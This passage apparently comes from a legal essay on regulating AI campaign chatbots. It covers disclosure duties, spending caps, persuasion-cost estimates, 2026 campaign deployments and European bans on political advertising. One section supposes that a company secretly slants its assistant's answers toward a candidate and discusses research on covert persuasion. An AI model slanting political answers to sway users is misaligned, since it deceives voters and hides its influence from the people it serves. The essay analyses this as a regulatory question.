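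Six justices thus rejected the free speech defense, although they did not agree on a test. Six accepted the trial court's way of counting violations and six thought the total penalty was not excessive, but only three held both views. The penalty stood because there was no majority to affirm or reverse it. Counting each ad once, as Justice Salvador Mungia proposed, would have cut the civil penalty in half. Meta wanted to count one violation per request, which would have come to $360,000 at the same tripled rate.

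Justice Helen Whitener reasoned that a disclosure rule does not stop anyone from speaking, so exacting scrutiny is enough even when the rule binds a platform instead of a candidate. She considered milder options and found that each would give voters less information. For example, a label that only identified ads as political would not show users where an ad came from or why they were targeted. Experts for the state had testified that people may see an ad differently once they know why it was aimed at them.

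Mungia would have applied a more lenient test than exacting scrutiny, which he thought exists to protect people's freedom to associate, as when a law exposes the donors to an unpopular cause. In his view, Meta was selling advertising space and had no such association to protect. In dissent, Justice Sheryl Gordon McCloud answered that political advertising is political speech no matter who carries it, and that the court should have let a jury weigh the disputed evidence about costs.

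That evidence favored the state. The state's expert estimated that Meta could add a Washington section to its Ad Library for about $200,000. Meta's expert said that identifying every political ad would require ongoing human review but did not estimate how much. Meta already collected all the required information and had built similar sections for other countries.

### Why platforms may walk away

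The Fourth Circuit, another federal appeals court, had ruled the other way in *Washington Post v. McManus* (2019). After Russian interference in the 2016 election, Maryland required online platforms, including newspaper websites, to publish who bought their political ads and for how much, and to keep further records for state inspectors. Several newspapers sued, and the court held that the law failed even exacting scrutiny. The judges observed that websites carry political ads for money and will drop them if the paperwork is more trouble than the revenue is worth, whereas candidates will put up with it because they want to win. They also noted that Russian operatives had relied heavily on unpaid posts, which the law did not cover.

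Meta, Google and Yahoo all stopped taking political ads in Washington, much as the Maryland judges would have predicted. Whitener called Meta's ban "self-imposed" and irrelevant to the legal test, but a law can reduce speech by making it unprofitable, which is why the U.S. Supreme Court protected the Los Angeles bookseller in 1959. The dissent was right that such effects matter, and it also warned about smaller campaigns, which depend on cheap online ads. But Meta could not say even roughly what the rule costs, which a company should be able to do if it claims a rule is ruinous in court.

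Meta asked the U.S. Supreme Court on November 13 to hear the case. In its *Petition for Writ of Certiorari* (2026), Meta asks whether a state may impose disclosure duties that make it "financially irrational" for platforms to carry political speech, and argues that the Washington ruling conflicts with McManus. The conflict is real but narrower than Meta suggests, because the Fourth Circuit confined its holding to news outlets and declined to discuss social media. The Supreme Court does not appear to have acted on the petition as of early December. A Washington judge has paused the order requiring Meta to comply, according to Law360's *Meta Wins Stay Of Wash. Ad Case Amid High Court Cert. Bid*.

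In its *Application to the Hon. Elena Kagan for an Extension of Time* (2026), Meta argues that only preventing corruption can justify burdens on political speech. A list of the age groups that saw an ad does little to prevent bribery. If the justices accepted Meta's argument for disclosure laws, states could no longer defend advertising records, or a register of campaign chatbots, simply as a way to inform voters. To do so, the justices would have to depart from *Citizens United*, which upheld disclosure partly because it helps voters judge who is speaking.

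### A label for a campaign chatbot

California's bot disclosure law, passed in 2018, was an early attempt to deal with programs like the chatbot that argues for Measure 4 in 200,000 separate conversations. It forbids using a bot to communicate online with a person in California with the intent to mislead them about its artificial identity, in order to deceive them about the content of the message and influence their vote or sell them something. Anyone who clearly discloses the bot avoids liability.

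This law has a good chance in court because it punishes deception regardless of which side the bot supports. But it would do little about Measure 4, because a chatbot that introduces itself as an automated assistant complies, and the experiment by Gallegos and colleagues suggests that its arguments would work about as well with that disclosure as without it. The law applies to automated accounts on websites and apps, so it probably does not cover a chatbot that sends ordinary text messages.

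A more useful label would read "Automated assistant for the Yes on 4 campaign." It gives voters the fact that mattered in the bias experiment, and it resembles the sponsor notice that the U.S. Supreme Court upheld for television. The law should cover chatbots on both sides, whether they praise or attack, to avoid the problem in Montana. Adding "instructed to win your vote" would make the aim clearer, but the campaign could object that its name already conveys this and that the state is coaching voters to distrust it. The sponsor's name should stay on the screen throughout a long conversation, because a voter may forget the opening message.

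Drafters also need to say which messages count. Federal election law defines a mass mailing as more than 500 pieces of "identical or substantially similar" mail within 30 days. Letters that differ only in details such as the recipient's name, job or location still count as substantially similar. But a sender could use a system to write to one voter about property taxes and the next about school buses, and argue that no two of its thousands of letters are substantially similar. A law written for machine persuasion should count together all the messages that a system produces under the same instructions.

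### What a chatbot's record would hold

An advertising record works because many people see the same ad. Washington's list of required items no longer fits when every voter gets a different message. The campaign can still report its total cost and sponsor, but "a copy of the advertisement" could now mean 200,000 conversations. The chatbot typically wrote 614 words per conversation in the experiments by Chen and colleagues, so its side alone would total about 123 million words. If each conversation counted as an ad, Washington's maximum penalty for failing to produce them would be $2 billion before tripling.

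The description of the audience causes a worse problem. "Women aged 35 to 44 in Spokane" describes thousands of people who might see an ordinary ad, but the audience for a message written to one voter is only her. The conversation might also reveal that she is behind on her rent or disagrees with her husband about the measure. A neighbor who knows those facts might still recognize her if her name were removed.

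Filing the logs confidentially with the state would not solve this. California had promised to keep the donor lists in Americans for Prosperity private, but it accidentally posted nearly 2,000 confidential documents online and lost the case. A state archive of what voters told a campaign would be more sensitive than those lists. The state also could no longer use Mungia's argument for a lenient test, because he relied on the absence of any burden on people's political associations. Voters would have good reason not to ask a campaign questions if they knew officials could read them.

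The campaign's standing instructions to its chatbot, called the system prompt, are better suited to the public record. The system prompt is the closest thing a chatbot has to a single advertisement, and it normally contains no voter's details. The prompt for Measure 4 would show that the chatbot must argue for the measure, which facts it may use, and whether it should avoid mentioning the cost. Opponents could then respond to the campaign's whole approach without reading any private conversation.

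Campaigns would resist disclosing their prompts, because prompts also contain strategy. In *Perry v. Schwarzenegger* (2010), a federal appeals court gave a campaign's internal discussions of strategy and messages some First Amendment protection from disclosure in a lawsuit. A state could reply that prompts, unlike a memo between consultants, shape what voters hear. It could also reduce the burden by letting campaigns withhold passages about which voters to contact, or by publishing prompts only after the vote. That delay would still let researchers and prosecutors use the prompts, but it would be too late for rivals to respond.

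Prompts can also reveal too little. In the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, extra training made some chatbots considerably more persuasive, and such training does not appear in the prompt. A campaign could file a prompt that only tells the model to be helpful, while using a model that a consultant had trained to favor the measure. The record should therefore name the model, describe any extra training and list the kinds of personal data the system receives.

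Sample conversations would help check these statements. An election agency or an independent group could pose as different voters, such as a retired landlord and a student who rents, ask the chatbot the same questions and publish its replies. This would expose conflicting promises without putting any real voter's words in the archive. The campaign could keep the real logs for a limited period, and a court could order it to produce particular ones if there were evidence of fraud. Voters would remain free to publish their own conversations.

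A state also has to decide who must keep the record. Washington requires this of businesses that sell the service of communicating political messages or producing political material. That probably includes a firm that texts voters for a campaign, but a campaign that runs its own chatbot on a rented model sells no such service, and the model's developer may not know what its customer is doing. Placing the duty on the campaign would close this gap and weaken the objection that succeeded in McManus, since a campaign that wants Measure 4 to pass is unlikely to stop talking to voters because it has to file a prompt.

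## Spending limits when persuasion gets cheaper: NRSC v. FEC

A legislature could limit how much a campaign spends on a chatbot instead of regulating the chatbot's messages or disclosures. Officials could enforce such a limit without reading any messages. Britain caps campaign spending, but American courts have blocked most such caps since 1976, and the U.S. Supreme Court removed another in June 2026. Even a lawful cap limits spending, which becomes a poorer measure of influence as persuasion gets cheaper.

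### Giving and spending

In 1974, after the Watergate scandal, Congress limited both what people could give to federal candidates and what candidates and their supporters could spend. In *Buckley v. Valeo* (1976), the Supreme Court upheld the limits on giving and struck down the limits on spending. The justices reasoned that a donor who can give only $1,000 can still show support and speak in other ways, but that a cap on spending reduces how much a campaign can say and how many people hear it.

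Contributions also carry a greater risk of corruption than independent spending. A large contribution to a candidate may buy a favor, while someone who spends money without consulting the candidate has less to bargain with. The law therefore treats spending coordinated with a candidate as a contribution. A supporter who designs a $50,000 texting campaign on her own makes an independent expenditure, which the government may not limit. If the candidate's manager tells her which voters to text, the $50,000 counts as a contribution and is about fourteen times what she may give for one election.

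Congress had also wanted to even out the influence of rich and poor. The justices called the idea of restricting some speakers to strengthen others "wholly foreign to the First Amendment". Equalizing influence, unlike preventing bribery, requires officials to decide how much each side ought to be heard, and those officials are candidates themselves.

In *Citizens United*, the Supreme Court applied this reasoning to corporations and let them spend without limit on independent political speech. It overruled a 1990 decision that had allowed Michigan to restrict this spending. The 1990 decision rested partly on the view that a corporation's wealth is a poor measure of how many people share its political views. It was the closest the Court had come to accepting the worry that a speaker with few supporters can produce a large volume of speech.

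In 2011, the Court went on to strike down an Arizona program that gave candidates extra public money to keep up with better-funded opponents, and in 2014 it removed the limit on a donor's total gifts in national elections (Martin and Totenberg, 2026, *Supreme Court strikes down limits on political party spending*).

### Party money

The Federal Election Commission (FEC), which enforces these laws, explains in *Supreme Court finds limits on coordinated party expenditures unconstitutional* (2026) that political parties had a special allowance for spending in coordination with their candidates, on top of the ordinary contribution limits. In 2026, a national party committee could spend between $65,300 and $130,600 with a House candidate and up to $4,071,800 with a Senate candidate, depending on the state. The Supreme Court had upheld these limits in 2001, in a case from Colorado.

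On June 30, 2026, six justices overruled that decision and struck the limits down in *National Republican Senatorial Committee v. Federal Election Commission*. The challengers included JD Vance, who was running for the Senate when the suit began. By the time the case reached the Supreme Court, the federal government agreed with the challengers, so the justices appointed a lawyer to defend the law.

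Justice Brett Kavanaugh, writing for the majority, considered four possible reasons for the limits.

Congress originally wanted to reduce wasteful and excessive spending. Kavanaugh noted that nobody in the case defended this aim, but he rejected it anyway, along with any attempt to level the playing field. Congress may not decide "how much political speech is too much". It also may not protect candidates from their own party's influence, since part of a party's role is to persuade its candidates. Kavanaugh also rejected the concern that big donors gain access and gratitude. The government may target only quid pro quo corruption, meaning the exchange of money for an official act, or the appearance of it.

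The remaining argument was that donors could use parties to get around the limits on gifts to candidates. Kavanaugh called this concern serious but thought three other rules dealt with it. The law limits how much donors may give a candidate, counts money they instruct a party to pass on as a gift to that candidate, and requires parties to publish what they receive and spend. He added that most states let parties coordinate freely with their state candidates, and that there was no evidence this had led to corruption. He also thought the limits on coordinated spending had weakened parties compared with outside groups. Political action committees raised over $15.7 billion in the 2024 election cycle, while parties raised $2.7 billion.

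### Kagan's $551,300 check

Justice Elena Kagan, joined by Justices Sonia Sotomayor and Ketanji Brown Jackson, described how a donor could now legally get around the limits. A donor may give a candidate $7,000 across the primary and general elections. But the candidate can set up a joint fundraising committee with the national party and all 50 state parties. The donor can then write one check for $551,300, which includes $7,000 for the candidate, $44,300 for the national party and $10,000 for each state party. The state parties usually pass their shares to the national party, sometimes on the same day.

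Before the ruling, the party could use little of that money to pay the candidate's own bills, but now it can pay for advertisements, rent or catering. Kagan pointed out that a campaign in this case had produced an advertisement by itself and sent the party the invoice. The rule against earmarking does not prevent this, because everyone involved already knows where the money will go and the donor never has to give an instruction.

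Kagan better explains how the money moves. The majority's best evidence is the experience of the states, but a lack of proven bribes is limited evidence about whether people make secret deals.

For machine persuasion, it matters more that the dissent also based its argument on corruption. None of the nine justices suggested that Congress could limit party spending because it persuades too many voters or because one side has more money. Neither opinion would support a state that capped spending on chatbots because they are so persuasive.

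The state's position is even weaker for a ballot measure, because there is no candidate to bribe. In 1981 the Supreme Court struck down a city's limit on contributions to committees that campaign on ballot measures.

### What the ruling leaves in place

The limits on gifts to parties still stand, although Martin and Totenberg wrote that parties can now raise unlimited funds. In *NRSC v. FEC*, a law firm's guide for clients, Hong, Ricciardelli and colleagues add that national parties still may not accept corporate contributions, and that outside groups such as super PACs still may not coordinate their spending with candidates. States with similar limits on parties will have to consider whether they can still enforce them.

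The change could lead parties to adopt chatbots faster. A national party can now build one system, give it each candidate's positions and voter lists, and pay the whole bill, with no limit on the amount. The old limit for most House candidates would have covered about 17,700 conversations at $3.68 each, one of the research estimates described below.

### Equality as a legitimate aim in Strasbourg

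European law approaches spending limits differently. In *Bowman v. United Kingdom* (1998), the European Court of Human Rights considered a British law that barred people from spending more than £5 to promote a candidate during an election without a candidate's authorization. Phyllis Bowman, who ran an anti-abortion group, had about 25,000 leaflets distributed in Halifax before the 1992 general election. The leaflets set out the local candidates' views on abortion. Prosecutors charged her, but a court acquitted her because the charge came too late.

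The Strasbourg judges accepted that Britain could pursue equality between candidates as part of protecting the rights of others. But by 14 votes to 6 they found the £5 limit disproportionate, because it left Bowman with practically no way to publish her leaflet, while newspapers could freely support or oppose any candidate and parties could advertise nationally. Britain later raised the limit to £500.

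Cheap persuasion could therefore help a European government defend a low cap. The judges asked what a person could do with the permitted sum, and £5 in 1992 bought very few leaflets. If a modest sum now pays for conversations with hundreds of voters, the same cap restricts a speaker less than it once did. But the judges would also have to consider the cost of finding people who want to talk, which has not fallen in the same way.

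### What it costs to change one mind

Chen and colleagues tried to measure that cost in 2025, in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*. In their first experiment, a chatbot and a video of a human speaker each raised support for an immigration policy by about five percentage points after five weeks, so gaining one lasting supporter took about 20 conversations. The researchers then tested three ways of getting people to talk.

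| How the researchers found people | Cost per conversation | Cost per persuaded voter |
|---|---|---|
| Advertisements on Meta's platforms | $3.68 | $74 |
| The same, with a $1 payment for talking | $2.64 | $53 |
| Prolific, the survey website | $2.39 | $48 |

Running the model cost about five cents per conversation, or one to two percent of the total. Nearly all the money went toward getting people to talk to it. A better way to attract people would therefore lower the cost of persuading a voter, while a cheaper model would hardly change it.

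The $100 figure for conventional campaigning, by contrast, assumes that an advertisement on YouTube has only 1 percent of the effect of a video in a paid survey, because people pay less attention to it. This was the lowest estimate from the 12 experts the researchers asked, and the median was 14 percent. The researchers assumed that chatbots would keep their full effect. With advertising at $50 per thousand views, the 1 percent estimate gives a cost of $100 per persuaded voter.

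At the median estimate, the same formula gives about $7, which makes advertisements far cheaper than chatbots. Advertisements cost less than chatbots if they keep more than about 2 percent of their survey effect. The researchers acknowledge that their assumptions may favor chatbots. Their figures help show how the money is spent, but they do not establish that chatbots persuade more cheaply.

Better models may have changed the comparison since then. In the benchmark by Chen and colleagues, newer chatbots raised support for the same policy by 20.3 points right after the conversation, up from about 13 in the earlier study. If the lasting effect grew in proportion, persuading a voter would cost roughly $31 to $47. But nobody knows whether the lasting effect grew, because the benchmark measured opinions only immediately after the conversation.

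### Campaign chatbots in 2026

The best-documented case comes from Wisconsin's Supreme Court election in April. According to Wisconsin Public Radio's *Thousands of Voters Chatted with AI Bot Before WI Supreme Court Election* (2026), an outside group called Defend Our Courts texted more than 1.1 million people it had identified as undecided. The messages supported the liberal candidate, Chris Taylor, and offered answers from "a virtual assistant". Over 10,000 people replied, about one percent. Deseret News (2026) reports that the conversations took place in less than three weeks and that Convos, the firm behind the chatbot, trained it on Taylor's voting history and policy positions.

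Taylor won by a large margin, and the chatbot probably had little to do with it. If one in 20 conversations won a lasting supporter, 10,000 conversations would have gained about 500 votes. Neither account gives the price, but at three cents per text, the messages would have cost about $33,000, or $3.30 per conversation. That is within the range the researchers found on Meta and Prolific.

Other firms report similar volumes. In NPR's *Getting campaign text messages ahead of midterms* (2026), a partner at Vector Political says the firm sent 2.5 million texts and had 20,000 to 30,000 conversations, which is also about one per hundred texts, although some voters presumably received several. Convos worked with 10 campaigns in 2025 and aimed for more than 100 in 2026. It had signed up roughly half of them by July. A person usually writes the first text, and the chatbot takes over if the voter answers.

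Campaigns are paying for more than persuasion. The chatbots also record which issues voters raise, and campaigns use this to plan later messages. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* describes Ace Parsi, a Democratic House candidate in West Virginia who is "personally pretty against AI" but used chatbots because he wanted voters to feel that somebody was listening.

Campaigns also use ordinary AI subscriptions. Slashdot's *How US Campaigns Are Already Using AI to Try to Sway Voters* (2026) relays a Washington Post finding that 39 congressional candidates had reported paying OpenAI for one. A spending report lists a subscription the same way whether staff used it to correct press releases or to write thousands of different letters.

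### A $1 million cap

Suppose a country that allows spending limits caps each campaign at $1 million. If persuading a voter costs $100, a campaign can persuade 10,000 voters. If chatbots cut the cost to $50, it can persuade 20,000. That could change the result of a race the campaign would otherwise lose by 15,000 votes, without anyone breaking the rule. To keep the total at 10,000, the legislature would have to lower the cap to $500,000, and lower it again whenever the cost fell.

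The second 10,000 voters would be harder to find than this arithmetic suggests. If one in 20 conversations persuades someone, persuading 20,000 people takes 400,000 conversations. When the researchers offered $1 in a Meta advertisement, 102 of the 8,253 people who saw it said anything to the chatbot. At that rate, the campaign would have to reach about 32 million people, roughly the population of Texas, so in most elections it would run out of willing voters before it ran out of money.

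A cap can also still keep candidates on an equal footing, the aim the European Court of Human Rights accepted in Bowman. If the cost of reaching each person halves, two candidates with the same budget and access to the same models can both reach twice as many people, and neither gains on the other. But the cap fails to limit the total amount of persuasion or the influence of outsiders, who can do more with any sum the law allows them.

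### An assistant's owner who buys nothing

Suppose a company owns an assistant that a million of a state's voters use regularly, and slants its answers toward one candidate. A shift of one percentage point would move 10,000 of them. The eight-week covert experiment estimated an effect of roughly that size, though it could not rule out zero. The campaign in the previous example had to spend its entire $1 million to move as many people, at $100 each. The company has bought no advertising, sent no texts and paid nobody to talk to voters, because its users came to it with their own questions.

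A spending cap would probably not cover an assistant's slanted answers about candidates. Federal law defines an independent expenditure as spending on a message "expressly advocating the election or defeat of a clearly identified candidate". An assistant that mentions one candidate's achievements and leaves out her failures doesn't tell anybody how to vote. The company might also claim the exemption that lets newspapers publish editorials without reporting them as campaign spending. Even if a court did count the slanted answers as an independent expenditure, Citizens United would allow the company to spend as much as it liked.

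Candidates can also influence assistants without the owner's help. In Marketplace's *Candidates campaign for AI attention* (2026), Jordan Haines of Run for Something, a liberal-leaning group that encourages people to run for office, says candidates have "an immense amount of control" over what chatbots say about them. Rewriting a campaign website so that assistants will repeat its claims costs very little, so it would barely count toward a spending cap.

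### Counting compute

One way to repair the cap is to count computing power as a contribution. Federal law already treats a free service to a campaign as a contribution worth the service's usual price, and it bars corporations from contributing to candidates. An AI company that let a candidate use its models for free would therefore break existing law.

The trouble is that the computing costs so little. At five cents per conversation, the computing for 100,000 conversations is worth $5,000, and a single donor's $3,500 limit would cover 70,000 of them. The slanted assistant adds close to zero extra cost, because the company would have answered those users anyway.

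Valuing an assistant's help by the size of the audience it reaches would come closer to what the candidate gains. At the researchers' prices, finding people for 100,000 conversations cost between $239,000 and $368,000. A rule could apply that rate, much as the law would value free airtime from a television station.

In the United States, a limit based on this value could apply only if the company had coordinated with the candidate. If a candidate asked the company to favor her and hinted that she would oppose new AI regulation, that would be close to the exchange of favors that Kavanaugh said the government may prevent. His opinion also did not change the coordination rules for outside groups. Congress would probably need to write the rule, because the FEC's definition of coordinated communications excludes most online messages that nobody pays to place on someone else's service. Investigators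 would also have to prove that the candidate made the request, since a company that favors her for its own reasons may produce the same answers.

### Counting contacts

A legislature could instead limit how many people an automated system may contact. Falling prices would not weaken this limit. A cap of 100,000 texts, for example, would allow the same number however little each text cost. At Wisconsin's response rate, that many texts would lead to about 900 conversations.

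An American court would consider the limit's purpose. Limiting the number of messages to keep chatbots from having too much influence would conflict with *Buckley*, because it would reduce the quantity of speech even more directly than a spending limit does. The state would have a better justification if it wanted to protect people from unwanted messages. Federal law has long restricted automated calls to cell phones without the owner's consent, including political calls. Political consultants challenged that law in *Barr v. American Association of Political Consultants* (2020), but the Supreme Court struck down only its exception for calls collecting government debts. The Federal Communications Commission applied the law to AI-generated voices in 2024, after calls imitating Joe Biden told people in New Hampshire not to vote in the Democratic primary. Texts to a stored list of voters mostly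 fall outside the law's rules on automatic dialing, because the Supreme Court interpreted those rules narrowly in 2021.

A limit on unwanted texts should therefore cover every sender, commercial or political, and texts sent after the recipient replies should not count toward it. Someone who replies to a campaign's chatbot with a question about property taxes no longer needs that protection. The state would also have to treat related groups as one sender, or a campaign's allies could form ten committees and get a separate limit for each.

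None of this would affect the assistant's owner, because users always start the conversations. A limit that counted those conversations would cut off people who had asked for information, so it would need a much stronger justification.

A European legislature could defend a limit on contacts more directly, as a way to keep candidates equal. After *Bowman*, it would have to set the limit high enough for a small group to reach the voters in one town.

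## Bans on paid political advertising in Europe: Animal Defenders International v. United Kingdom

Besides capping campaign spending, many European countries ban all paid political advertising on television. The European Court of Human Rights ruled against two such bans, in Switzerland and Norway, before upholding Britain's by nine votes to eight in *Animal Defenders International v. the United Kingdom* (2013). The British case matters for chatbots because the court accepted that the power of a medium can help justify restricting political speech on it.

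### Why the Swiss and Norwegian bans failed

The European Court of Human Rights allows states only a narrow margin for restricting political speech or debate on other matters of public interest. A group campaigning on the treatment of animals gets protection similar to that of the press.

In January 1994, a Swiss group called VgT tried to buy national television airtime for a 55-second film responding to the meat industry's commercials. The film showed pigs gnawing at iron bars in a noisy hall, compared such halls to concentration camps, and told viewers to eat less meat. The company that sold the airtime refused, and the Swiss courts upheld the refusal because the law banned political advertising on radio and television. The Swiss government argued that the ban stopped wealthy groups from buying a political advantage, kept broadcasters independent of powerful sponsors, and left some advertising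 revenue for newspapers.

In *VgT Verein gegen Tierfabriken v. Switzerland* (2001), the judges accepted these aims but still found a violation. Nobody had suggested that VgT was a powerful financial group, and it had no other way to reach the whole Swiss public. The judges also doubted that the problem was very pressing, because the ban did not cover newspapers. They accepted that a ban on political advertising might be lawful in other circumstances.

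Norway lost *TV Vest As & Rogaland Pensjonistparti v. Norway* (2008) after fining a local station for running advertisements for the small Pensioners' Party. Norway too had argued that advertising would let powerful financial groups market their opinions, according to ECHR Blog's *Television Commercials for Political Parties* (2008). But the Council of Europe's *TV Vest As and Rogaland Pensjonistparti v. Norway* explains that the party got almost no television coverage, so the ban put it at a disadvantage against its larger rivals.

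### A girl in a chimpanzee's cage

Animal Defenders International, a London campaign group, wanted to broadcast a 20-second film in which a girl in chains emerges from the shadows of an animal's cage. In the last shot, a chimpanzee sits in the same position. In April 2005, the body that cleared television advertisements rejected the film because the group's aims were mainly political. British law has banned political advertising on television since 1954, and the current version covers any attempt to influence public opinion on a matter of public controversy. Judge Françoise Tulkens pointed out in her dissent that a company could still have used a chimpanzee to sell its products.

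The government feared that wealthy groups would dominate political debate by buying advertising. Lord Bingham, who gave the leading opinion when Britain's highest court upheld the ban in 2008, began with the marketplace of ideas. He assumed that truth will prevail over time if people debate competing views in public, but thought this required a reasonably level playing field. Otherwise the public might come to accept an idea "by dint of constant repetition" rather than on its merits.

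Parliament knew that the ban was legally risky. The minister responsible told members that, because of *VgT*, the government could not state that the bill was compatible with human rights. This was the first time a government had made such an admission since the Human Rights Act of 1998. Officials considered a narrower law that would ban party advertising at all times and other political advertising only around elections, with limits on airtime and on broadcasters' revenue from it. They concluded that this law would be very hard to operate and would still allow a lot of political advertising. Several specialist bodies supported keeping the full ban, and Parliament passed it without a dissenting vote.

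### One rule for every advertiser

The Strasbourg majority gave this review considerable weight. It asked mainly whether Parliament had good reasons for a general rule, whereas the judges in *VgT* had asked whether Switzerland had good reasons to silence that particular group. The more convincing Parliament's reasons were, the less the rule's effect on one group mattered. Britain had to show only that Parliament had stayed within its margin of appreciation, not that no milder rule would have worked.

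A general rule has advantages over case-by-case decisions. If officials had to decide which groups were poor or harmless enough to advertise, they could favor causes they liked, and every refusal could end in court. A rich sponsor could get around a spending cap by creating many small groups and giving each the maximum. The majority also stressed that the ban covered only paid political advertising on radio and television, so the group could still join broadcast discussions, hand out flyers and show its film on the internet, where it was already available. European countries had no common approach. Of the 34 that the court reviewed, 19 banned paid political advertising in some form.

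Ó Fathaigh (2013), in *Case Law Strasbourg Animal Defenders v UK*, considers the ruling a substantial departure from the earlier cases. The Court's reasoning supports this view, because it had counted the Swiss ban's restriction to broadcasting, which left newspapers open, against Switzerland but counted the same limit in Britain's favor. The later reasoning makes more sense, because a ban that leaves other media open restricts less speech, and a government can have a serious concern about one medium alone.

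The eight dissenters wrote two opinions. Five of them could not understand how essentially the same ban could be necessary in British democracy but not in Swiss democracy. They thought the court still had to apply its usual standards, even if Parliament had debated the ban carefully. They also objected that Britain was protecting small groups from being outcompeted in political advertising by forbidding them to advertise, which they compared to locking "the gates to the cricket field" instead of leveling the pitch. Tulkens, joined by two others, argued that most European countries managed with narrower rules and that Britain had produced no expert report on whether it could do the same.

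Tulkens has the better argument on this point. The majority's fear of front groups was reasonable, but other countries had tried milder rules, and the court could have asked for evidence of how those rules had worked.

### Equality and the American objection

An American court would almost certainly strike down the British ban, which is content-based and rests on the equality argument that the US Supreme Court rejected in *Buckley*. Baroness Hale, one of the British judges who heard the case, called the dominance of political advertising in the United States the "elephant in the room" and described the case as a balance between free expression and "voter equality". The Strasbourg court had already accepted a similar aim in *Bowman*.

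The two systems also differ over whether to trust legislators to write election rules. American judges suspect that politicians will write rules that protect themselves. Bingham thought elected politicians would be "peculiarly sensitive" to what democracy needs, and the Strasbourg majority likewise deferred to Parliament's experience. Animal Defenders raised the American objection, noting that the parties in Parliament benefited from the ban because they got free broadcasts and campaign groups did not. The majority counted those broadcasts in the ban's favor because they gave the main political competitors some access, but this does not answer the objection for groups that are not parties.

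Unlike Justice Kennedy in *Sorrell*, the Strasbourg majority treated persuasive power as a reason for regulation, but only when access to that power was unequal. To justify regulating chatbots on this basis, a European government would therefore have to show both that they are persuasive and that money determines who can use them.

### Why television was special

The majority had to explain why Britain could ban a film from television when people could watch it online. It said radio and television had an immediate and powerful effect, which was stronger because they were familiar entertainment in the home. Internet users choose what to look at, so the judges thought online information lacked the same "synchronicity or impact". They saw no evidence that influence in Britain had shifted enough between the two media to make special rules for broadcasting unnecessary.

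The evidence for television's power was weak. The Strasbourg judges mostly cited their own earlier rulings, going back to 1994, and one of the British judges had considered television's power beyond serious debate. Better evidence came from advertisers, who paid large sums for airtime, which suggests that they expected it to work. Animal Defenders itself wanted television because of its reach. Tulkens thought online information was already coming to have as much impact as broadcasting, or more. Whoever was right in 2013, a finding about the internet in Britain at that time is little guide to AI assistants now.

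The majority's two reasons also have mixed implications for chatbots. A conversation has no synchronicity, since no two voters receive the same one. This makes it less of a shared national event than a television advertisement, but harder for opponents to answer. Whether the user has chosen to hear a political argument depends on how the conversation began.

### Television, newspaper or canvasser

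A campaign's own chatbot is most like a canvasser at the door, because the voter can end the conversation, although it works on a far larger scale. That scale alone does not make it comparable to television under the government's argument in *Animal Defenders*, which was that most campaign groups could not afford airtime. Chatbots cost much less to run, so banning them could take a useful tool away from the groups the British ban was meant to help.

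A paid political message inside a general assistant is closer to a television advertisement, because the user, like a viewer, has not chosen to hear it. If a few companies control access to most users, they can also charge prices that exclude small groups.

When the company itself slants the assistant's answers, the nearest comparison is a newspaper editorial, although a newspaper prints the same editorial for all its readers. A ban on paid advertising would not apply, because nobody has paid for the slant. British broadcasters have a separate duty to treat political controversies impartially and keep their own opinions out of their programs. Extending that duty to assistants would be a large step, because Article 10 expressly allows governments to license broadcasters but does not mention software companies, and newspaper readers have no right to an impartial paper.

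### What a government would have to prove

If Britain extended its ban to paid political messages in AI assistants, a zoo could pay an assistant to recommend a visit, but Animal Defenders could not pay it to mention how zoos treat chimpanzees. The government could defend this much as it defended the television ban, by arguing that the rule would cover only paid political messages and would spare officials from judging each cause.

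The government would first need to show that the messages influence people in ordinary use. The paid survey experiments cannot show this, and the eight-week field experiment found almost no effect. The government would need to know how many British voters see such messages, how much attention they pay and whether their views change. It would also need advertising prices and market shares to show that small groups could not afford to compete. The court would probably not demand proof that an election had gone wrong, but it would expect Parliament to have studied this evidence and considered milder rules, such as a label or a limit on how much one sponsor may buy.

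In 2013 the majority upheld the television ban partly because Animal Defenders could still use the internet. The government could rely less on that reasoning to defend a wider ban, because each extension to a new medium removes one of the alternatives that made the original ban acceptable. If the government banned paid messages in assistants, the group could still use websites, social media and its own chatbot. Banning the group's chatbot as well would be much harder to defend, because it would stop people from hearing an argument they had asked for.

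### When a hostile state interferes

These cases concern what a government may do to protect public debate, whereas *Bradshaw and Others v. the United Kingdom*, decided on July 22, 2025, concerned what it is required to do. Three members of Parliament complained that Britain had neither properly investigated Russian interference in its elections nor set up an effective legal framework against it. They relied on Article 3 of Protocol No. 1, a separate guarantee that requires free elections under conditions that ensure "the free expression of the opinion of the people" in choosing the legislature.

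The judges accepted for the first time that this guarantee may require a state to protect its voters against a foreign government. The duty arises if there is a real risk that a hostile state's interference will impair the very essence of voters' right to choose their legislature freely. The voters' own state may then have to take protective measures and keep them under review. It has no separate duty to investigate every plausible complaint, but it could breach the guarantee if it flagrantly failed to look into credible allegations and that failure left it unable to protect voters.

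There was substantial evidence of interference, and the British government itself thought it almost certain that Russian actors had tried to interfere in the 2019 general election by spreading leaked documents online. The judges found the interference serious enough that it could impair the essence of the right, but unanimously found no violation. Britain's first response had shortcomings, but two parliamentary committees had investigated thoroughly. Parliament had then passed three laws that, among other things, required online campaign material to name its promoter, created an offense of foreign interference and set up a register of foreign influence. The court gave Britain wide discretion over how to respond because governments do not agree on what works.

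The judges acknowledged that an influence campaign's effect on individual voters or an election result is hard to measure, but they did not accept this as a reason for governments to do nothing. They also warned of a "very fine line" between fighting disinformation and censorship, and said that any countermeasure must satisfy Article 10. Russia, for example, had violated free expression by forcing organizations and journalists to label themselves "foreign agents". A government therefore could not defend a crackdown on critical chatbots merely by citing *Bradshaw*.

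The judgment is now final because the court refused to send the case to its Grand Chamber, which hears the most important cases, as De Naeyer (2026) reports in *The Bradshaw Show*. De Naeyer reads the ruling as setting a very high threshold for finding a violation: a "flagrant failure" that destroys the essence of the right. The judges used the word "flagrant" only about investigations, but the threshold for other failures also seems hard to reach, since they accepted serious evidence of interference and still found Britain's belated response sufficient. De Naeyer sums up the court's message to governments as "experiment away", though the judges will step in if a measure goes too far. The ruling therefore helps a government that wants to act more than it helps voters who want to force it to.

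Judge András Jakab agreed with the result but wanted clearer standards. According to De Naeyer, he listed measures that governments could consider, including identity checks, ways to slow the spread of viral posts and bans on microtargeted political advertising. He did not think the guarantee required them.

### Persuasion from inside the country

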